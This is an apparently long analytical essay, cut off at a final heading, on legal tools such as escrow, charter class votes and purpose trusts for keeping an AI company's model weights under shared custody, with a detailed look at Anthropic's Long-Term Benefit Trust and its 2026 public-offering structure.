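In escrow, a neutral holder keeps property and releases it only under conditions the parties have agreed on. Software companies have long used escrow for source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to repair a program. A hospital that buys software, for example, usually receives only the version that runs, so nobody could fix it if the vendor went out of business. The vendor therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, and the agreement lists the events that entitle the hospital to a copy. When the hospital reports such an event, the agent notifies the vendor and releases the code if the vendor does not object within a set period, typically a week or two.

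Weight custody needs two changes to this arrangement. A software vendor keeps its own copy of the source code, but an AI company under custody must have no copy of the weights that it can use alone. The outside holder would therefore keep a key needed to decrypt the weights, and the company could store the encrypted files. The holder must also never release the key just because the custodians haven't objected, or the leadership could get it by sending a request while they were away.

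What the holder does next depends on who gives the instructions:

- If the company alone asks for the key, the holder must refuse, however senior the person asking. A holder who complied would break the escrow agreement and could owe damages, although escrow agents usually limit their liability by contract.
- If the company and the required custodians ask together, the holder must release the key, even if it thinks they are being reckless. Its job is to check that the instructions meet the agreed conditions.
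- If the instructions conflict, the holder keeps the key until the two sides agree or a court or arbitrator decides. Suppose the company produces three approvals and one custodian says that hers is a forgery. The holder can bring the dispute to court itself in an interpleader action, in which a neutral holder asks a judge who is entitled to the property.

Escrow helps most with the last of these. It requires the leadership to persuade a judge to unlock the weights, whereas without it the custodians have to rush to court after the leadership has taken them. But escrow does not protect against a joint decision, and it does not protect copies kept outside it.

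### If the company goes bankrupt

Bankruptcy can weaken custody even when nobody is trying to evade it. In a reorganization under chapter 11 of the federal Bankruptcy Code, existing management usually stays in charge. The weights become part of the bankruptcy estate, the pool of property that the court supervises for the benefit of creditors. An automatic stay bars others from taking control of that property without the court's permission. The custodians could probably keep refusing requests for a while, but they could not safely move or delete the weights. The company could also ask the court to make them surrender their keys.

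A company in bankruptcy can ask the court to reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. Courts usually agree if rejection is a reasonable business decision. Rejection counts as a breach, so the custodians would have a claim for money, but they would rank with the company's other unsecured creditors and might collect only a fraction of it.

Software customers have a protection in a vendor's bankruptcy that custodians lack. Under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, a customer with a license to intellectual property can keep using it after the vendor rejects the contract, and keeps its rights under a related escrow agreement. Custodians have a right to refuse but no license, so the section does not protect them. Giving them a license would let them run the model themselves, which is not the purpose of custody. A clause transferring the weights to them when the company files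 for bankruptcy would probably fail too, because the Code overrides most terms that take property from a company for going bankrupt.

The greater danger in bankruptcy is perhaps a sale, because the court can approve a sale of assets free of many other people's claims, and the buyer might get the weights without the custody agreement. Leaders of a healthy company would be unlikely to file for bankruptcy just to escape custody, since they would have to explain themselves to a judge and creditors, but a struggling AI company with a dangerous model might have to file.

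### The example company with and without an independent party

Suppose the five custodians are the only counterparties to the example company's agreement, and all six parties must consent to any amendment. If the leadership asks the custodians to end the agreement and all five accept, custody ends, and an escrow holder who receives their joint instruction must release the key. If one refuses, the leadership can wait for her term to expire and appoint someone friendlier, or break the agreement and pay damages. The leadership may not need an amendment at all, because the custodians can let the arrangement lapse by choosing not to enforce their rights.

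Adding a charitable foundation as a full party improves the agreement considerably and requires little beyond finding a suitable foundation. The agreement requires the foundation's written consent to any amendment, termination, waiver or replacement contract, and lets the foundation enforce the company's promises itself. The escrow holder may not release the key under any changed terms without the foundation's signature. The leadership could therefore win over all five custodians and still fail to end custody lawfully.

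A suitable outside party may be difficult to find. DeepMind's history is a reason to choose a foundation that the company does not own, fund or appoint, since the leadership could otherwise sign for both sides. Microsoft's history suggests avoiding a large investor or business partner, which might sell its consent or trade it for something else it wants from the company. It would be harder to buy consent from a foundation whose own rules forbid it to trade away custody. But the foundation would lose almost no money from a breach, so it would depend on a court order as much as the custodians do. Its veto would also give the leadership another argument that the agreement takes too much authority from the board.

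Requiring the foundation's consent to changes in the agreement would also leave a gap. Three custodians could approve a single request to copy the weights to servers that the chief executive controls, and the foundation would have no say because the agreement itself would not change. To prevent this, the agreement would have to list copies that the custodians may never approve, such as any copy that someone could later use without their approval. The holder would have to reject requests for those copies even if all five custodians signed.

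## Charter provisions and shares with veto rights

The example company could put its three-of-five custody rule in its charter, where section 141(a) allows limits on the board that might be unenforceable in a contract. The rule would then last until somebody amends the charter or finds a way around it. How hard either is depends on who holds the votes and whether the charter includes a few phrases that drafters often leave out.

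### Amending a charter

Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, requires two approvals for most charter amendments. The board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable, which means stockholders cannot start the process themselves. Holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock must then vote for the amendment, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The amendment takes effect once the company files it with the state.

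A company can change its stated purposes in the same way. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns about AI safety. But in a Delaware company, an ordinary majority can delete a public purpose, and the company's public benefit status with it, unless the charter requires a larger one.

One way to demand more is a supermajority, such as 75% of all votes. Under Section 242, changing a supermajority rule takes the same supermajority, so a bare majority can't first lower the threshold and then repeal the clause it protected. The other way is a class vote. Suppose an independent foundation owns the only share of a special class, the custody share, and the charter requires that class's separate approval for any change to the custody rule. The table compares these rules when leadership and its allies hold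 80 million of the company's 100 million ordinary votes.

| Rule for deleting the custody clause | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority of all votes | Leadership wins easily |
| 75% of all votes | Leadership wins with 5 million votes to spare |
| 85% of all votes | Leadership falls 5 million votes short |
| Majority, plus the custody share's class vote | Leadership loses if the foundation refuses, even with all 100 million ordinary votes |

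A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, while all others carry one, can reach 80% of the votes with 29% of the shares. The 85% rule might not hold for long either, because leadership could buy the votes it lacks or have the board issue about 33.4 million new shares to its allies. The rule would also let anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes block a change for reasons unrelated to safety. The class vote avoids both problems because ordinary shares don't count toward it.

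The statute gives every class of shares, even one that otherwise has no vote, a separate vote on amendments that change the number or par value of its authorized shares or harm its own "powers, preferences, or special rights". In a 2024 case about Fox Corporation, Delaware courts held that nonvoting stockholders were not entitled to a class vote on an amendment shielding officers from damages for carelessness, because the amendment took away no right peculiar to their class. For the same reason, changing a custody clause outside the custody share's own terms might not require a class vote. The charter should therefore make the veto a power of the custody share itself and expressly require that share's vote on any change to custody. Anthropic already has a similar special class of shares, held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, that elects directors.

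### Merging the charter away

Leadership that cannot amend the charter may be able to replace it through a merger. Section 251 of the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* ordinarily lets two companies merge if both boards and a majority of each company's voting stock approve. It does not give a separate vote to a class of shares that will lose its rights. If leadership creates an empty subsidiary and merges the company into it, the subsidiary's charter replaces the old one, which removes the custody clause.

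Delaware judges tolerate this because of a doctrine called independent legal significance, under which a step that complies with one section of the corporation law is valid even if another section would have blocked the same result. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the Delaware Court of Chancery gave an old example in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024). In 1936, the state's highest court refused to let a company cancel unpaid dividends by amending its charter, but in 1940 it let another company do so by merger.

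The main protection comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998). Avatex created a subsidiary, Xetava, and announced that it would merge into it. Holders of Avatex's preferred stock would receive common stock and lose their special rights, and Xetava would then rename itself Avatex. But Avatex's charter required two-thirds of one series of preferred stock to approve any "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" that materially harmed the series' rights.

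The Court of Chancery ruled that the holders had no vote, relying on *Warner* (1989), in which preferred stockholders had lost a similar argument. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because, unlike the charter in *Warner*, this one mentioned mergers in the relevant clause, and a merger that leaves a charter with no legal effect repeals it. The justices also told future drafters that a right to vote on an "amendment, alteration or repeal" gives no vote on a merger unless the clause also mentions mergers.

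Those words may still be too weak to protect custody. The Avatex stockholders accepted that they would have no vote on a merger that cashed them out. Leadership might therefore arrange a merger that pays the foundation a few dollars for its share, then argue that the clause does not apply. Giving the custody share a separate vote on every merger would be safer. Investors may dislike letting a foundation block a sale of the company, so the charter could exempt mergers in which the surviving company adopts the same custody rule and gives the foundation an identical share.

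The clause should also use the word "vote". *Matulich v. Aegis Communications Group, Inc*, the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of a 2008 decision, concerns a preferred stockholder with a contractual right to "consent" to a merger. A short-form merger is a quick procedure for parent companies that own at least 90% of each class entitled to vote. The court distinguished the right to consent from a statutory right to vote, so the parent could use this procedure without owning 90% of the preferred stock.

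Another procedure lets a company use a merger to place a new holding company above itself without a stockholder vote, unless its charter expressly requires one. The holding company must copy the old charter, and the original company must get the approval of the holding company's stockholders for anything that previously required stockholder approval. Custodians who own no shares don't have this protection. The copied clause might bind only the holding company, while the weights stayed in the original company. The charter should therefore require the custody share's vote on this kind of merger too.

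### Moving to another state

Since 2022, a Delaware company has been able to convert itself into a company of another state if a majority of its voting stock approves. Before then, every stockholder had to agree, including holders of nonvoting shares. In 2024, The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, proposed using the new rule to move to Nevada. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, held about 49% of the votes, so the proposal was almost certain to pass.

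A stockholder objected that the move would replace the entire charter, which required two-thirds of the votes to "amend or repeal" certain articles. Fioravanti held that the two-thirds rule applied only to amendments under section 242. He reasoned that high vote requirements must be clear, and that drafters had known for decades which words would extend them to other transactions.

When the legislature relaxed the rule on conversions, it also provided that charter restrictions on mergers would cover conversions, but only for companies incorporated before August 1, 2022. An AI company incorporated on or after that date needs a charter that mentions conversions by name, because the words "or otherwise" may not cover them. In a 1992 case that the Delaware Court of Chancery discussed in its Trade Desk opinion, a charter restricted changes made "by amendment" to the charter "or otherwise", and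 the judge held that this restriction did not cover a merger.

A careful custody clause would list conversions and every other way of leaving Delaware. The foundation could then agree to a move on condition that the new charter kept the custody terms, although enforcing them would depend on another state's law. If the clause omitted conversions, the foundation could still argue that the move was unfair, because Delaware judges test directors' actions first for legal authority and then for fairness. Fioravanti decided only the question of authority, and the stockholder preserved his claim of unfairness. A move whose only purpose was to escape custody would invite a fairness challenge, but a judge's view of fairness is much harder to predict than the result of a class vote.

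### Moving the weights to a subsidiary

Leadership might instead try to avoid the charter's restrictions by transferring the weights to a wholly owned subsidiary. Section 271 of the Delaware Code, in *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, requires a stockholder vote when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, but a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary needs no vote unless the charter requires one. If the custody rule restricts only "the corporation", leadership could argue that the subsidiary is a separate company and free to run the model.

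The charter can close this route by covering every entity the company controls. It should require the custody share's vote on any transfer, license or pledge of the weights, whether or not they amount to substantially all of the company's assets. Each subsidiary that receives weights should have the same rule in its charter, and the parent should need the foundation's approval to change that rule. Otherwise the parent, as sole stockholder, could vote to change it without the foundation.

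Clear wording of this kind can defeat even a transaction that outside directors consider necessary. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.* (2022), a developer of glasses-free 3D screens had raised about $160 million, had no revenue, and had defaulted on its loans. A committee of outside directors agreed to transfer all the developer's assets to a new company that its lenders would set up, but the charter required a vote of the Class B stock for any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all the company's assets or intellectual property.

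The Court of Chancery excused the company from holding the vote, partly because older law had let directors of a failing company transfer its assets without one. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed and enforced the charter. The ruling is encouraging for a foundation with a custody share, but the winners in *Stream TV* were the company's controlling family, who owned most of the Class B stock and had tried to undo the outside directors' deal. A class vote protects whoever holds the shares, so founders must never acquire the custody share.

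Stockholder approval requirements that first took effect on or after August 1, 2023, do not apply to certain transfers of pledged assets to secured creditors unless the charter expressly covers those transfers. The safest course is to bar the company from pledging the weights without the custody share's vote. A charter also cannot control a model that an unrelated company trains. If leadership and the main investors founded a second company, hired the same researchers and trained the next model there, the custody share would cover only the old model. Other stockholders might sue over the diverted business, but they would probably seek compensation for themselves rather than custody of the new weights.

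### Issuing new shares

The board could dilute the foundation's class vote by issuing more custody shares, though not by issuing ordinary shares. If the charter authorizes 1,000 custody shares and the company has issued only one, the board could issue the other 999 to friends of the chief executive, leaving the foundation with 0.1% of the class. The charter should therefore authorize only one custody share. Increasing that number would ordinarily require the foundation's approval, but Section 242 lets a charter waive this protection in advance. Companies often do so to make fundraising easier, so the drafters must leave the custody share out of any waiver.

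The custody share should also be its own class, not one series within a larger class of preferred stock. If it were one series among several, holders of the other series could outvote the foundation in some votes. Troutman Pepper (2023), a law firm, warned that section 242 "can be a trap for the unwary" and described a dispute in which the distinction between a class and a series decided whether a company needed a separate vote to authorize more shares.

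A company can also issue new shares through a merger. In *Benchmark v. Vague* (2002), an investor asked Delaware courts to stop a merger and an issue of new senior stock that would push its own preferred stock lower in the order of payment. Its protective clauses did not clearly cover mergers, and it lost. The company had also argued that a different investor could waive the protections on everyone's behalf. A custody charter should let only the foundation waive its own vote, and should not let the company buy back the share without the foundation's consent.

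### The Reuters Founders Share

The news agency Reuters gave a special share to an independent body, the Reuters Founders Share Company, but this did not stop one family from taking control. The body existed to protect the Trust Principles, drafted in 1941, the first of which was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". At the end of 2007, according to Thomson Reuters, there were about 1.4 billion ordinary shares in addition to the body's single £1 share. Reuters also capped each shareholder's stake at 15%.

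In May 2007, Reuters agreed to an £8.7 billion merger with Thomson, a Canadian media company, that would give the Thomson family's holding company 53% of the combined business. The Founders Share Company backed the deal. Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) reported that journalists' unions accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses through the trust's principles". The merger went through in 2008.

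According to the Founders Share Company, in an account published by Thomson Reuters, the family's company, Woodbridge, promised in return to support the principles and vote its shares accordingly. Woodbridge also promised not to transfer its majority to anyone who had not made the same commitment, unless the Founders Share Company consented. The principles would apply to the whole combined business, and the share's previous rights would revive if Woodbridge's stake fell to 35% or less. That has looked unlikely, since Thomson Reuters reported the stake as 70.56% in a later filing.

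The veto holder remained in place. *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009), published by The Baron, a news site about Reuters, describes concern over a plan to redeem and cancel the Founders Share in the group's British company. The editor-in-chief replied that the trustees would continue their work. Thomson Reuters reported that one Founders Share in the Canadian parent was still outstanding at the end of 2023. In The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013), the trustees' chairman said he would recommend using the share to block any sale of the editorial business.

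The trustees may have judged the deal correctly. The principles were meant to protect independent journalism, and a supportive majority owner might do that better than scattered shareholders would. But the rule against control by one interest was about as absolute as its drafters could make it, and the trustees still accepted a 53% owner. They agreed to the deal, so nobody had to get around their veto with a merger or share issue. An AI company's foundation could likewise accept a new owner, or a looser custody rule, in exchange for promises about safety.

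### Can owners who agree always undo it?

Some skeptics think no legal precommitment can bind an AI company, because its owners can always undo it if they agree.

A charter can require a class vote before certain changes, which means the company needs the agreement of that class's stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced such votes in both *Avatex* and *Stream TV*. A clause declaring that the charter can never change would be fragile, since section 242 lets a company amend its charter "in any and as many respects as may be desired". Skeptics argue that if the board voted for a change the charter forbade, a judge would probably allow it as long as the stockholders agreed. They are right about cases where all the stockholders agree, but the foundation is a stockholder, so it would have to agree too.

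They also argue that a nonprofit with the power to enforce a commitment can decide not to use that power, and Reuters's reporting supports this. A nonprofit can be pressured into that decision as well as persuaded. Fan and Nguyen recount that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was chief executive again within five days, under a reconstituted board. A foundation that blocked a valuable use of the weights could face similar threats from staff and investors, even if its share entitled it to block that use.

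The skeptics' doubts about judges and governments apply better to more drastic schemes, such as a company's promise to destroy its weights if it ever took the lead over its rivals. A court might be reluctant to wipe out the stockholders' investment, creditors would object, and a government might step in to save a valuable technology. Custody leaves the weights intact. It can deprive stockholders of a profitable use of the model, but they bought their shares subject to a charter that allowed the refusal. People consider each request, so custody also doesn't need an automatic trigger that must never go off by mistake.

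A government could still defeat custody by changing the law. Delaware's legislature rewrote the rules on conversions in 2022 and on transfers to secured creditors in 2023. Both times it preserved protections in many existing charters, so a law aimed at custody shares already issued would depart from its recent practice. But the company's importance to the economy or national security could give legislators a reason to pass one.

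The last objection is that the outsider may have a financial reason to excuse a breach. Suppose a company gave an outsider 90% of its shares, which would gain votes only if the company broke its promise. The outsider would then have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to decide that breaking it was fine. A custody share can avoid this by paying no dividends and having no resale value, much as the Reuters share had a face value of £1. The foundation would then gain nothing financially whether it said yes or no, so its resistance would depend on its members' convictions unless the law also gave them a duty to refuse.

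## Trusts that hold shares or weights

A trustee can have a legal duty not to trade away a veto. A foundation's directors have duties too, but often to a mission broad enough to permit such a trade. A trust begins when someone, called the settlor, transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but may use it only as the trust allows. Suppose trustees held the example company's custody share for the purpose of keeping the weights under shared control. If they voted to abolish custody in return for a large gift to a safety charity, they would probably be in breach of trust, even if the charity did good work.

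The settlor gives up control along with ownership, except for any powers the trust document reserves. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, publishes the agreement for the trust behind it. That agreement covers which actions require the settlor's consent and how the settlor can release its powers. When a company is the settlor, its leadership exercises any powers the company keeps, so a custody trust should reserve very few.

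### Revoking, changing and enforcing a trust

Under the traditional American rule, a settlor can revoke a trust only if the document reserves that power, but many states now presume that the settlor can revoke it. A custody trust should therefore state that the company cannot revoke it. Even then, the company could achieve nearly the same result if it kept the power to rewrite the trust's purpose or choose its trustees. The law also often lets a settlor undo an irrevocable trust if all the beneficiaries agree. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could refuse, so the document should name somebody outside the company who must consent to any change.

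Trustees normally leave office as the trust document provides. A court can also remove a trustee for a serious breach or for being unfit to serve, but ordinarily not just for disagreeing with the company. This limit on the courts gives trustees little protection if the trust document lets the company dismiss them whenever it likes.

Purpose trusts have traditionally been hard to enforce because they have no beneficiary who can sue, as a child can when the trustee of a family trust steals the money. Judges long refused to uphold most private purpose trusts for that reason, but Delaware now permits them by statute. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, cite section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, which allows the trust document to designate who may enforce the trust.

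The choice of enforcer matters a great deal for custody. If the example company named only itself as enforcer, the only people entitled to complain about the trustees would be the leaders who had won them over. A safety nonprofit with its own lawyers would be a better choice. The company could also set up a charitable trust, which a state attorney general can enforce.

### Owning shares compared with owning weights

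A trust can own shares in the AI company, or it can own the weights themselves. These arrangements restrain leadership in different ways.

| | Trustees own voting shares | Trustees own the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the weights | The company | The trustees |
| Trustees' main power | Electing and removing directors, or voting on charter changes | Setting the terms on which the company may use the model |
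| If an executive secretly copies the weights | The executive wrongs the company, and its board decides whether to sue | The executive wrongs the trustees, who can sue in their own name |
| If the company trains a stronger model | The shares carry the same votes as before | The trustees own the new model only if the company transfers it |

Trustees who hold shares can influence the people who control the weights, but this can take time. If the chief executive copied the weights, the trustees would have to find out, meet, replace some directors and wait for the new board to act. That might take weeks, or longer if they disagreed about what had happened. Trustees who owned the weights would also have to find out, but they could then go straight to a judge.

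Shares are useful to a trust for longer than weights are, because the votes still count however many models the company trains. Weights lose much of their importance once a successor is ready, so a trust that owned only the 2026 model would hold little of importance by 2028.

### Can a trust own weights?

No court appears to have decided what kind of property weights are, but trade secret law fits them best. Information counts as a trade secret in the United States if it is valuable because others do not have it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model easily meet the first condition, and should meet the second if the company has good security. The owner of a trade secret can sell it or put it in trust, so trustees could own the secret even if the weights stayed on the company's machines.

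Trade secret law protects the weights only while they are secret, so the trust would lose most of what it owned if they became public. The law also does not stop anyone from independently training a similar model. The trustees would have to keep the weights confidential while the company's engineers used them every day, so they would depend on the company's security and need the right to inspect it.

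Copyright is a weaker basis. American copyright protects original works by human authors, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in a model. The company might argue that its engineers' choices of data and design are creative enough to make the weights their work, but a judge could easily reply that the engineers did not choose the numbers. The trust document should transfer any copyright that exists but should not depend on it.

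Trustees can own hard drives that hold copies of the weights, but owning a drive does not mean owning the information on it, and someone can copy the files without taking the drive. Courts in different states disagree about how far the ordinary rules against taking other people's property apply to electronic files. Holding part of the decryption key would give trustees more practical protection than owning all the drives.

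### Licensing the weights back to the company

A trust that owned weights would have no data centers or engineers, so it would license the model back to the company. The license might let the company serve customers and do routine research, but require three custodians to approve any new purpose or additional copy.

If a trust owns the weights and licenses them to the company, the argument about the board's authority changes. Under a custody contract, the board gives up some of its power over an asset the company owns, whereas a licensee uses someone else's property, and owners commonly restrict what licensees may do. Laster's test for governance arrangements in *Moelis* does not cover ordinary commercial agreements, and a license that the company pays for looks much more like one. The company's lawyers should not rely too heavily on this distinction, because a judge might still see a governance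 arrangement if the company gave its weights away for nothing and immediately licensed them back.

Breaking a license would also be more serious than breaking a promise to custodians. Using the weights outside the license's terms could be misappropriation of a trade secret as well as a breach of contract, and deliberate theft of a trade secret can be a crime. The trustees' losses might include the value of the model, not just their fees. They could also end the license, but they might never do so, because it could cut off millions of customers and bankrupt the company over one unauthorized copy. A sensible license would let the trustees take smaller steps, such as suspending new uses while they investigated.

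Trust ownership of the weights would also make bankruptcy somewhat less dangerous. The company's bankruptcy estate would include its rights under the license but not the weights themselves, so a buyer could not simply acquire them free of custody. However, creditors would scrutinize the original transfer, and could ask a court to reverse it if the company was insolvent at the time and received much less than the weights were worth.

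The hardest part would be making the transfer. An AI company that gives away its best model may be disposing of substantially all its assets, which requires a stockholder vote, and directors would have to explain why the transfer served the company. Investors that already have rights to the weights, as Microsoft does at OpenAI, would keep those rights. Founders could avoid some of these problems by creating the trust before the company has a valuable model and agreeing to transfer each new one when training ends. But that agreement would be another promise that later leaders could break, and the trust would own no weights until the company transferred them.

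The agreement would also have to cover models that the company makes from the one held in trust. The company could fine-tune the weights, or train a smaller model to imitate the original's answers, and then argue that it owns the result. The trustees should own any such model unless they agree otherwise.

A trust that owned the weights and held all the keys could itself misuse the model. The example company would do better to give the trustees ownership and divide the keys among the five custodians. The trustees could then sue over a breach without being able to run the model.

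### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the best-known trust at an AI company, owns a share in the company and elects directors. Anthropic does not describe it as owning the weights of any Claude model, holding keys to them, or approving their use.

The idea for Anthropic's trust dates to 2021, when the company's first major investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". By Anthropic's 2023 account, the company spent the next two years improving the legal structure, then created a class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. The trust is a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five voting trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A separate administrative trustee, a Delaware institution, holds a few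 narrow powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware law.

Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business. Its example of their role was making sure that the company's leaders had reasons to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by nation-states, instead of putting being first to market above all else. Trustees can therefore affect the security of the weights, but only through the directors they choose.

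Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described its terms. Anthropic chose the original trustees, who would choose their own successors after consulting its directors and chief executive. Each trustee would serve a renewable one-year term. The trustees could ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company could withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

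The original terms allowed important changes to the trust in three ways:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree to one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of the stockholders could make a change without the trustees. The required majority would rise over time.

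The company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders that had owned enough of the company for long enough. The public had no evident way to make trustees do their job if they neglected safety, but investors could argue in court that the trustees had failed to balance the trust's aims if they pursued safety at great cost to investors. Trustees therefore had more reason to worry about being too strict than about being too lax.

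### What changed when Anthropic went public

When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, it disclosed a much more elaborate structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

- Class T, a single share, lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It generally has no vote on other matters and no claim on profits.
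- Class F, also a single share, belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.
- Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. It carries votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits.
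- Class N carries the same financial claims as Class A, but its holders, mainly business partners, can vote only when the law gives them a vote.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a summary of the final prospectus, reports that the trustees can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of those four seats requires an extra approval. The founders' share determines the other three. A majority of the trustees appoints new trustees after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, a requirement that resembles the old duty to consult.

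Issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' share votes as most of the co-founders wish. If they cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. It disappears after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders at the company. The trust's share has no expiration date.

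Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. The other three trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth position was vacant.

Four days before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust's rules were undisclosed and that the trust could block important decisions. The filing's summary of the Class T share doesn't list a general veto. The trustees could presumably still block a decision indirectly if the four directors they had chosen voted against it. But the trustees can't simply instruct those directors, who must use their own judgment.

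### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can do so through the extra approval required for one board seat. According to TechCrunch reporting that appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trustees nominate that director, or try to remove them without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can withhold its approval and put the question to the company's employees.

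Suppose the founders have elected three directors and the trust has chosen four. The designated director begins voting with the founders' three, giving the founders' side a four-to-three majority. The trustees try to remove the director, but the committee objects and the employees support the committee. The director therefore stays, and the founders' side keeps its majority.

The founders could also benefit from an empty seat. If the committee and the employees kept rejecting the trustees' candidates, the board might be split three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the chief executive could usually break a tie under the charter that applied shortly before the offering. If the new charter kept that rule, an empty seat would be nearly as useful to the founders as a friendly director.

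So Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can win, at least in a dispute over control of the board. To do so, the founders need the committee to object and the employees to agree, and the trust still chooses three directors without this check. The founders have some influence over the committee because its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

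Employees are harder to predict. They might vote against leaders who wanted to weaken security, and engineers who would refuse to copy the weights might also refuse to support whoever asked. But they work for the people in the dispute. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a competitor loses the voting stock. Some of the leadership's sharpest critics might therefore have given up their votes by leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that after OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, most of the directors who had dismissed him left. TechCrunch observed that Anthropic's structure seems to make that kind of employee power official.

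Winning control of the board would not by itself let the founders abolish the trust. A charter amendment removing the trust's power to elect directors would harm the special rights of Class T, so Delaware law would ordinarily give that class a separate vote, which the founders could not carry with their 50.1%. That vote would do little to protect the weights, however, because Anthropic's board controls them. A majority friendly to the founders could change how the company protects the weights while leaving the trust and its share untouched.

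### How the trust can end

Outsiders have had difficulty following the documents that govern the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an early reading of the company's charter, found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust required votes reaching a "Transfer Approval Threshold". By early October 2026, according to loops, the charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. It gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Loops inferred that any such power must be in the still-private trust agreement. Later that month, Anthropic filed agreements on the trust and on the founders' company as exhibits to its registration statement.

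According to TechCrunch, the founders can choose to end their special share ten years after the offering. Once it ends, the trust can end if holders of 85% of the common stock vote to end it, or if the trustees decide to withdraw and the board approves.

An 85% vote would be very difficult to win in a widely held public company, where many stockholders never vote. The difficulty depends partly on which shares count. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, but both hold nonvoting Class N shares. If the 85% included those shares, the two companies could block the vote together. If it covered only Class A, they could not vote unless they acquired voting shares.

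It could be much easier for the trustees themselves to withdraw. They would need the board's approval, but by then they would have elected most of the board, so the exit might in practice depend on a few trustees and the directors they had picked. The same weakness allows custodians to consent to the end of custody, and a rule against stockholder interference does not fix it.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. KSL reported that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. A hostile buyer would ordinarily need more than one election to replace most of the board. If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the charter provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This offers some protection, but directors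 have wide discretion in balancing that purpose against profit.

### Notice before a capable model is transferred

One of the trust's rights concerned models directly. According to loops, the charter in force shortly before the offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic had announced in 2023 that Class T stock included a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business.

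Notice gives the trustees time to respond to a transfer, but not the power to veto it. If Anthropic proposed to move a model to a new subsidiary or sell it to a partner, the trustees could object in private, question the directors they had elected, or replace them before the transfer happened. This could work well against a lawful deal that took months to negotiate, but much less well against an executive who copied the weights in secret, since that person would be very unlikely to notify the trustees first. The executive could also argue that making a copy inside the company was not a transfer.

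It is unclear whether the trust's right to notice survived the offering. Anthropic adopted a new charter for its listing, and the opening summary in the October filing mentions the trust's power to elect and remove directors but not this right, though a short summary may have left it out. If the right is gone, the trust has lost the only known provision that tied it to the movement of models.

For the example company, notice would be useful alongside custody but a poor substitute for it. The charter could require written notice to the trustees 30 days before any transfer, define a transfer to include every new copy outside the approved systems, and forbid any transfer without this notice. A technical control should also alert the trustees automatically, since they cannot rely on people planning a breach to report it.

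### The critics and Anthropic's case for flexibility

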